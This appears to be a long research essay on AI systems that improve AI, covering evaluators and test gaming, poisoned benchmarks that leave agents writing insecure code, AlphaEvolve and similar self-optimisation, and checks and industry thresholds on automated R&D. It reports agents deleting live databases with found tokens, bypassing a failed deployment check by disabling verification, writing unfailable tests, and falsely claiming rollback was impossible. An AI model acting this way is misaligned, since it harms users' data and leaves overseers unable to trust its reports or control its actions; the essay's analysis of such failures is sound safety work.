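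The pattern may partly come from how researchers detect improvement, since they can demonstrate it reliably only where good tests exist. Tan and colleagues' count of improvement loops is similarly limited because it records where people have built loops, not how much the loops achieve. Still, the results on self-criticism suggest that weak evaluators do hold systems back.

A strong evaluator also needs protection. If the agent can rewrite the statement it has to prove, it can replace "no file name crashes the program" with "no file name without a space crashes the program". The proof checker would correctly accept a proof of the new statement, but "March hours.csv" would still crash the program.

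### When a system outgrows its tests

A good system outgrows frozen tests, as the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent nearly did with Polyglot. Someone then has to write harder ones, and that may well be an AI. Chen and colleagues found at least five projects from 2026 that improve the evaluator alongside the system it judges. One of them develops the tests together with the code they check.

Adding tests can mislead as easily as deleting them. If an agent that passes 60 of 100 tests adds 100 easy ones that it already passes, its score rises from 60% to 80%. Evaluators can avoid this by running the old and new agents on both sets of tests and reporting the results for each set separately. Suppose the old agent passes 97 of the 100 original tests and 30 of 100 harder ones, while the new agent passes 98 and 52. The harder tests show an improvement that the original tests could barely detect, and the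 original tests show that the agent hasn't lost its earlier abilities.

An AI can sometimes detect that its test has stopped being useful. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks adjusting the later training of a language model without human involvement. The development score kept reaching new highs while an external score stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. It could make this correction only because it had an external score to compare with.

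Who writes the harder tests also matters. An agent that misreads hours in a payroll file as minutes may make the same mistake in both the program and the test. It may also write a test that can't fail. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, gives these empty tests their own category in its system for detecting reward hacking.

Having someone else write the tests helps with both problems. A second AI could write them, but a copy of the same model may share the same misunderstanding. Chen and colleagues warn that errors tend to match when the system producing the work and the system judging it have the same weights. A person or a different model, working from the written requirements without seeing the program, is a safer choice. Whoever writes the tests can also run each new one on a deliberately broken version of the program. If the test passes, it isn't checking for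 that fault.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Developers often download public benchmarks to use as tests. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied three self-modifying coding agents and showed that a maliciously contaminated benchmark can leave lasting flaws in them. Later versions could then write insecure code on ordinary tasks outside the benchmark. The attack didn't always succeed, and its success depended partly on the model and on how the agent improved itself.

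Roesner and Kohno found that the contamination often survived more training on clean tests. A likely reason is that a clean benchmark can reward an agent for completing its tasks without testing whether the agent still has the flaw. Making the test files read-only doesn't help either, because the tests were bad before the agent saw them. Owners therefore need to know where each benchmark came from, and to keep a copy of the agent from before it first used that benchmark.

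## AI edits to the software that trains and serves AI models

The self-editing agents described so far rewrite the code around a model but not the model itself. Edits to the software that trains or serves models more directly affect what an AI company can build. If training takes less computing, the company can train the same model sooner or a bigger one for the same money. If serving users takes less computing, the company can use the freed chips for experiments.

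The software that trains and serves AI models suits an AI that edits code, because engineers can time the software to see whether a change made it faster and compare the new output with the old.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for a better program

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a coding agent built at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. An engineer marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

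1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the engineer has supplied.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving the lines to find and the lines to put in their place. A small, fast model supplies a large number of ideas, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
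4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, usually on easy tests first and on harder ones only if it does well.
5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

An AlphaEvolve search takes thousands of proposals, and the system can use about 100 hours of computing to test each one. The scoring function is outside the code marked for editing, so AlphaEvolve can't raise a score by changing the test.

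### The changes Google put into use

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, so those processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for ranking the machines that could take a job:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free scores −3, because the job would use half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 40 GB free scores −5.8. The rule ranks the first machine higher, where processors and memory will run out at about the same time.

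AlphaEvolve tested its candidate rules in a simulator, using records of past workloads. Engineers then checked the best one on more recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and installed it across Google's data centres. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the rule had by then been running for over a year. The change was also fairly safe. A bad rule would waste capacity, but it wouldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it, because Borg filters out those machines before applying the rule.

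The second change was to a kernel, a routine written for a particular kind of chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. It splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, timing each attempt on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for a final test. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

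Those two figures are enough to work out how much of the training time the kernel had been taking. A kernel that runs 23% faster does the same work in 1/1.23 of the time, which saves 18.7%. If $f$ is the kernel's original share of training time, then

$$f \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 0.053$$

So the kernel took about 5% of the training time. (If "23%" means that its running time fell by 23%, the share is 4.3%.) By Amdahl's law, even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only that 5%. A second 23% speed-up would save less than the first, about 0.8% of the original training time, because the kernel now takes less time.

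Shortening a training run by 1% is still worthwhile. If the run costs $100 million and its cost falls in proportion to its length, a few days of automated search can save $1 million.

Two other results from 2025 are weaker evidence. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But automated tools used later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup in a kernel for running a model on GPUs, the chips most AI companies use. Novikov and colleagues present this as a sign of what AlphaEvolve could do for compilers, and give no figure for the overall saving.

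### Deployed results from 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The agent had proposed an odd circuit that surprised the chip designers, who built it into the next generation of chips. In two days, it also found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), work that had previously taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it reduced the amount of data written to storage for each write request by 20%.

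The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, a much bigger gain than Google got with Gemini. Klarna's engineers, quoted in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), let the search make deep changes to the model's design, while the Gemini search could change only the tile size. Google's experts had probably also left fewer improvements for the search to find.

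During 2026, OpenAI gave its models a growing part in running their own systems. In February, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described researchers using early versions of the model to monitor and debug its own training run. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of GPUs in use as traffic rose and fell. That is an edit to a live system, but ordinary software has added and removed servers automatically for years, and OpenAI doesn't compare the model with such software.

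Two months later, Codex analyzed several weeks of user traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among a chip's computing cores. OpenAI had been splitting requests into a fixed number of chunks, which suited some kinds of traffic better than others. The new rules increased token generation speed by over 20%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that run it for users, and that its kernel work as a whole reduced the cost of serving by 20%. Sol also improved its own draft model, a small model that guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks these guesses in a single pass, and each correct one saves it some computation. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, launched its training, and stepped in when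 hardware failed or the training became unstable. These improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

This is a clearer case of self-modification than Argon's work on ADK, because Sol was changing software that it runs on. It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gained by having an AI do this. Engineers would have tuned the same kernels and found some of the same savings, and OpenAI doesn't estimate what share. The figures also come from posts that promote the models.

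### Anthropic's speed test and its repairs

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster than the original on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

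Anthropic warns against reading this as a real training speed-up, because the number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that engineers have tuned for years leaves much less to improve, and 23% on one kernel is probably closer to a good result there.

The rise from 3 to 52 is still informative because every model starts from the same code. The comparison with a person is less exact, since Anthropic gives a time for the researcher but not for Claude, and a researcher with a whole week might get well past 4.

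Anthropic's other two examples are repairs. In one, Claude diagnosed crashing training jobs in about two hours. Anthropic counts this among its most open-ended coding tasks, on which Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Those rates may be too high, because another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. The crash diagnosis was one of the better sessions, and even by these figures about one in four fell short.

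The other repair, the set of more than 800 fixes, made errors a thousand times less common in Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs send requests to Claude. Anthropic gives no starting rate, but if one request in 1,000 failed before the fixes, one in a million fails after them, and the share of successful requests rises by only 0.1%. For an agent that makes 1,000 requests during a single task, though, the chance of at least one error falls from 63% to 0.1%. Many agents retry failed requests, which would reduce the practical benefit.

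### What would have happened if the AI could only advise

People already make the final decision in many of these projects. Dmitrii Batkovich, an engineering director at the software company JetBrains, told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that engineers there still control the benchmark, the review and the release. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is so short that an engineer could have typed it in. An AI that could only advise would have had more trouble earlier, during the search.

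Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. If an engineer had needed five minutes to paste in each candidate, start the test and report the score, the work would have taken about 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Few companies would pay for that. The engineer could write a small program to do these steps, but then the AI's edits would take effect without a person in between, as they already do in AlphaEvolve.

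The effect on the other results varies a good deal:

| Result | If the AI could only advise |
|---|---|
| Google's 2025 circuit edit | No loss, since other tools found the same saving |
| Google's scheduling rule and kernel | A much slower search, which engineers might have cut short |
| OpenAI's rules for dividing requests | A short delay while engineers installed them, provided Codex could still read the traffic data |
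| Sol's draft model | Fewer experiments, and a pause after each fault until someone responded |
| Adjusting GPUs during a launch | The model's part lost, since a surge may end before a person acts on the advice; ordinary scaling software could do some of it |
| Anthropic's crashing jobs | A delay, perhaps most of the usual two to three days |
| Anthropic's 800 fixes | A delay of weeks, or no fixes at all |

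If each of the 800 fixes took 15 minutes to apply by hand, an engineer would need 200 hours, or five working weeks. That is far less than the estimated four years for the whole job, because most of the difficulty was in understanding other people's bugs, and an AI that only gave advice could have done that part. But Anthropic had already put off this clean-up for a long time, and the prospect of five weeks of dull work might have been enough to delay it again.

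### One-time savings and gains that speed up later gains

The scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's capacity every day, which amounts to a single, lasting increase of 0.7%. For growth to speed up, an edit also has to help people or AI systems find the next improvements faster.

AlphaEvolve's work on the Gemini kernel cut training time by 1% and reduced the time needed to tune the kernel from several months to days. If training a model takes 100 days, the 1% saving brings each new model forward by one day, which hardly affects how quickly anyone finds the next speed-up. The saving in tuning time recurs because new chips and new model designs need newly tuned kernels. Tuning four kernels one after another would take a year at three months each, but only 12 days at three days each. The team could use the time saved to look for improvements elsewhere. This raises the rate of later gains,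 but only once, unless AlphaEvolve itself keeps getting better.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with different models and found that it works better with stronger ones. This completes a loop in which AlphaEvolve reduces the computing needed for training, the savings help produce a stronger Gemini, and the stronger Gemini finds more speed-ups. The loop was weak in 2025, because a model trained with 1% more computing is barely better than the original. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each cycle takes months.

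OpenAI's savings in 2026 were much larger, and OpenAI writes that such improvements compound across its systems, meaning that they multiply. A 20% lower cost buys 1.25 times as many tokens per dollar, and a separate 15% gain in efficiency would raise that to 1.44 times. For growth to compound, the first saving would also have to make the second easier to find, which could happen if OpenAI spent the money it saved on more experiments. OpenAI expects optimisation to speed up, but it also plans to pass the savings on to customers as cheaper and more widely available AI, and savings passed on to customers don't pay for research.

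Google's assessments of how AI affects its research differ depending on what they count. In October, with AlphaEvolve already in regular use, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. Such help can produce large one-time gains in efficiency without making each round of progress faster than the last.

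## Checks between an edit and a live system

The speed-ups at Google and OpenAI would have been of little use if they had broken the systems they were added to. A company can put several checks between an edit and its users. Each catches only some failures, and an agent that finds a password with broad enough access can bypass most of the checks.

### Limited permissions

An agent can't delete a database if none of its credentials allow it to. Limiting permissions can therefore prevent accidents that nobody foresaw, but only if the owner knows which credentials the agent can reach.

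In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of a customer of the cloud company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem, found an access token on the customer's computer and used it to delete the storage that held the database. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but this one gave access to everything in the customer's account.

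Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. The agent had sent its request directly to Railway's API, which deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and added the same delay to the API, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

An agent can make bad changes even with a narrow permission. An agent that needs to update a payroll table can still write the wrong salaries into it.

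Permissions are also central to the dispute over an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing anonymous employees, linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, Kiro was working autonomously when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to 13 hours of downtime. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but the engineer working with it reportedly had broader permissions than usual.

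Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It says the incident briefly interrupted one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

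The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro made the change, and the employees' account also includes excessive permissions. As Amazon points out, a person with the same access could have done the same damage, so tighter access was a sensible fix whichever account is right.

### Isolated execution

A sandbox stops an agent's experiments from reaching live data. Replit, which sells a coding agent and hosts the programs it builds, lacked this separation in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out the agent and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

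At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The program was a demonstration, but it held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones, which lets the agent keep making edits where a mistake does less harm. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit.

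According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. But when a user publishes a new version, any changes the agent made to the development database's structure carry over to the production database. If the agent has deleted a column, publishing could remove live data. Keeping the two databases separate gives people time to notice such a mistake before they publish, but they still have to correct it themselves.

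Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything that needs network or host computer access breaks the isolation. Developers are therefore tempted to give agents access to the real system. Anthropic's internal log of agent mishaps includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database.

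### Protected branches

Most shared codebases have a main branch, the version the company builds its live software from. If the branch is protected, the server blocks a merge until it meets conditions such as passing tests and an approval from someone other than the author. This stops an agent that ignores an instruction not to merge, as happened in Grazier's project.

Branch protection doesn't help with actions that never go through version control. The agents at Replit and Railway changed databases directly, so a protected branch wouldn't have stopped either of them. An agent may also try to skip a check that blocks it. In one case from Anthropic's log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that turned verification off. The server has to enforce the check and give the agent no option to turn it off.

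A protected branch ensures that the required tests and reviews take place, but it doesn't check whether the change is good, either.

### What automated review catches

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic also looked back at earlier code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, if it had read every change.

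Those bugs had already got past engineers and tests, so they were probably harder to spot than average. Catching a third of them is a good result, though the other two thirds would still have reached users. The figure covers only bugs that caused incidents, and it holds only if the engineers would have acted on the reviewer's warnings.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check each other's findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a live service from authenticating its users. The engineer later said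 they wouldn't have caught it.

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The real error rate could be higher, since a busy engineer may ignore an incorrect finding without marking it.

On 26 March 2026, a change to Claude Code introduced a bug that made Claude keep forgetting why it had done things. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The change passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff.

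Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its reviewer again, along with the other codebases it needed for context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Automated review should therefore improve as models do, although better models will also write more of the code.

Many companies use the same agents to write and review code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. An agent that reviews its own code may repeat the mistakes it made when writing it, as it may when it writes its own tests.

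### Eight times as many changes

Suppose a company releases 1,000 changes a month, and 30 of them contain a defect that reaches users. AI then raises the number of changes to 8,000 without altering the share that are defective. There are now 240 defects. If a new automated reviewer catches a third of them, it stops 80 and lets through 160. Compared with the original 30, the increase is

$$8 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 5.3$$

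So users would meet more than five times as many defects, even though review had improved. To bring the number reaching users back to 30, the reviewer would have to catch 87.5% of defects. If the reviewer still caught a third, the share of changes with a defect would have to fall by about 81%.

Adding more checks helps less than it might seem. If each new check caught a third of what the previous ones missed, the company would need six new checks to get below 30. That calculation assumes the checks fail independently, but a bug that is hard for one reviewer to see is often hard for the next one too. The Claude Code bug got past close to six checks, or more than six if each review is counted separately.

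The example isn't an estimate for Anthropic. Anthropic's eightfold rise is in lines of code, and some of that code goes into internal tools that customers never use. A constant defect rate is still a reasonable starting assumption. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, and Anthropic expects it to be better than human code within a year.

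### Human review as a bottleneck

A human reviewer can catch a change that works as written but isn't what the company needs, like the four Argon edits that Weale and colleagues rejected even though every test had passed. People are less reliable at spotting a small fault in a long change, particularly when another change is waiting for review.

Anthropic writes that human code review has become a new bottleneck as its engineers push more code. This is another example of Amdahl's law, since writing code has sped up more than reading it. In March, before publishing that account, Anthropic had warned that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads".

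Meta has a similar problem. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and significant lines per human-approved change rose by 106%. Together, these increases roughly triple the amount of code to review per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and reviewers in some large groups face thousands of pending changes.

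AI review hasn't clearly made the volume of code changes easier to handle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Developers who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This could be because the busiest teams were the most eager to adopt it, so AI review may still save time. Developers found AI review more useful when their organisation set aside resources for review, moved some of the work to an earlier stage and directed reviewers to the most important concerns.

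### When approval becomes a formality

Testing whether reviewers are still paying attention requires planting something they should reject. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test, which used the prompts that ask a user to approve each command. Users normally approve 97% of these prompts.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

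The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

The result may not apply to every kind of approval. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the study while making the automated check its default. A prompt about one command is also much easier to approve without reading than a proposed change to an important program. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them may just have changed their minds about what they wanted, but people are clearly reading the plans.

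Anthropic's automated check makes mistakes that a careful person might not. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Being asked to "clean up" a pull request, for example, doesn't necessarily authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

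A person who controls the final step can still follow bad advice from an AI. In March 2026, several outages hit Amazon's retail website. Amazon says that none involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames the size of that incident on its own systems, which let one team's error spread further than it should have.

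This case is disputed too. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. It also cites a CNBC report that a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

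Human approval probably works best when limited to a small number of decisions that matter. If the company spends 15 minutes reviewing each of 8,000 monthly changes, it needs 2,000 hours, or more than 12 people working full-time. If it spends an hour on each of the riskiest 400, it needs 400 hours, and the reviewers have time to think. But the riskiest changes are hard to identify. The line that would have broken authentication at Anthropic looked routine, so a system that judged risk by the size of a change would not have selected it for review.

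### Staged release and monitoring

Some defects will get through review, so companies often release a new version to a small share of users first. If the new version of the payroll program crashes whenever someone opens it, a release to 1% of customers reveals the problem while the other 99% keep working.

A small release is less likely to reveal rare failures. If a system handles a million sessions a day, a release to 1% of them reaches 10,000. A bug that affects one session in 1,000 will appear about ten times on the first day, but one that affects one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing that day. Waiting longer or including more users improves the odds, but also slows the release or exposes more people to the bug.

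Checks also have to measure the right thing. The forgetfulness bug was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce waiting times, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep responses short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the instruction. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

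The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found this hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. Its internal use and tests didn't initially reproduce the problems, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the forgetfulness bug. Detailed user reports eventually led Anthropic to the causes.

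For changes that could make Claude less capable, Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts, a wider set of tests and soak periods, in which a change stays in limited use before wider release. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. These measures address real gaps, but they add waiting time that doesn't shrink when an agent writes the code faster.

### What a rollback leaves behind

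When monitoring finds a fault, the company can return to the previous version. This works well for ordinary software if the old version still runs and the damage hasn't spread. A payroll company can restore yesterday's program within minutes, then correct the payments that went out in between. Railway's 48-hour delay protects data in the same way.

Rollback is less effective when the faulty program has been writing other programs. Suppose an edit to a coding agent makes it leave out checks on who is allowed to see a file. The agent merges 50 changes a day for ten days before anyone notices. The company can restore the old agent in a minute, but the 500 changes are still in its software. Some may have altered tests or stored instructions that the restored agent uses, so the agent itself may not be fully back to normal.

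The Claude Code bug caused a mild version of this. Anthropic's fix on 10 April helped every later session, but it couldn't improve any poor code that customers had already accepted from affected sessions during the previous 15 days.

The problem gets worse if the company trains its next model on the faulty agent's code, because that model may learn to leave out the same check. The company can't then fix the fault by removing a single line, since training spreads what the model learns across its weights. It can go back to an older model and lose everything else the new one learned, or it can clean the data and train again, which may take weeks. More training on good examples might help, but in the work on contaminated benchmarks, flaws in self-modifying agents often survived it.

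Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers didn't intend, and Anthropic says this could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. Anthropic doesn't report having seen this happen, but if it did, keeping every old model might not be enough. If a flaw that began in the second generation only became visible in the fifth, the company would have to work out that the third and fourth were also suspect, possibly using tools that those generations wrote.

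An audit log can record which version of the agent made each change, what instructions it had and who approved the result. It doesn't prevent bad edits, but the company in the example could use it to list all 500 changes and check them again. The agent must not be able to edit the log, for the same reason that it shouldn't control its own tests. The agent's own account is not a substitute for the log. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

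The record also has to be complete. Anthropic says its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps, which is why it calls its figure of more than 80% conservative. Missing a few percent hardly matters when measuring productivity, but it would matter if the company needed to find everything a faulty agent had written, because nobody would know to check the missing lines.

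## Company and government limits on AI that improves AI

Some rules apply to the improvement process as a whole, because a company could check every edit carefully and still let AI take over more of its research than anyone had approved.

### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about the risks of advanced AI. They agreed on several red lines that AI systems should never cross. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winners known for their research on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, one of China's top computer scientists, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*.

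In its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, IDAIS says that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule also applies to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers a model that builds its successor without editing itself.

Much of today's practice passes this test. Engineers at Anthropic direct and review much of what Claude writes, so they provide both approval and assistance. The case is more doubtful when an engineer approves changes without reading them, because the engineer then provides hardly any assistance.

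Self-rewriting agents are harder to classify. Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed and started the Darwin Gödel Machine, but nobody approved each edit it made. The red line allows this if permission to start counts as approval, but forbids it, along with Hyperagents and AIDE², if every edit needs its own approval. A-Evolve-Training is probably the closest to a clear violation because it adjusted a language model's training for several weeks without human involvement, although people set it up.

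The words "able to" could make the rule even stricter, because an agent with write access to its own scaffolding is able to improve itself even if it never does. Taken literally, the rule would require developers to withhold that access, as Grazier did with merging, and many ordinary coding agents would violate it.

The red line forbids either very little or much of what companies do now, depending on how it is read. It has no legal force, although *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented it to them.

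### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have written more specific limits into their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for extra precautions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in Anthropic's current policy. The table compares them with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

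| Company | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research plausibly explains it | Risk reports and outside review, with no unconditional pause |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
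| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger security, and safety reviews that extend to large-scale internal use |
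| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same reviews, with stricter security |

Doubling the pace of AI progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the speed OpenAI classifies as Critical. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number, so the company has to judge for itself when it has reached that threshold.

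OpenAI's halt is the strongest consequence in the table, but the speed test could trigger it very late. If OpenAI waited three months before counting a fivefold speedup over 2024 as sustained, it would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The other test, whether a model has become a superhuman research scientist, might give an earlier warning if people can agree on when a model meets it.

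Anthropic also used to promise that it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company made this commitment in its original policy, from 2023. In March 2025 Anthropic set separate thresholds for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

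Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The policy now relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### METR's review of the July models

Reviewers with the same data can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. In August, Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said a figure above 2 was plausible.

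METR read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so METR had good reason to suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold concerns the speed of improvement, and a model can speed up research without yet being able to cause a catastrophe.

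METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for AI research.

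Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative for this study. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers know how much of the reasoning they are taking on trust.

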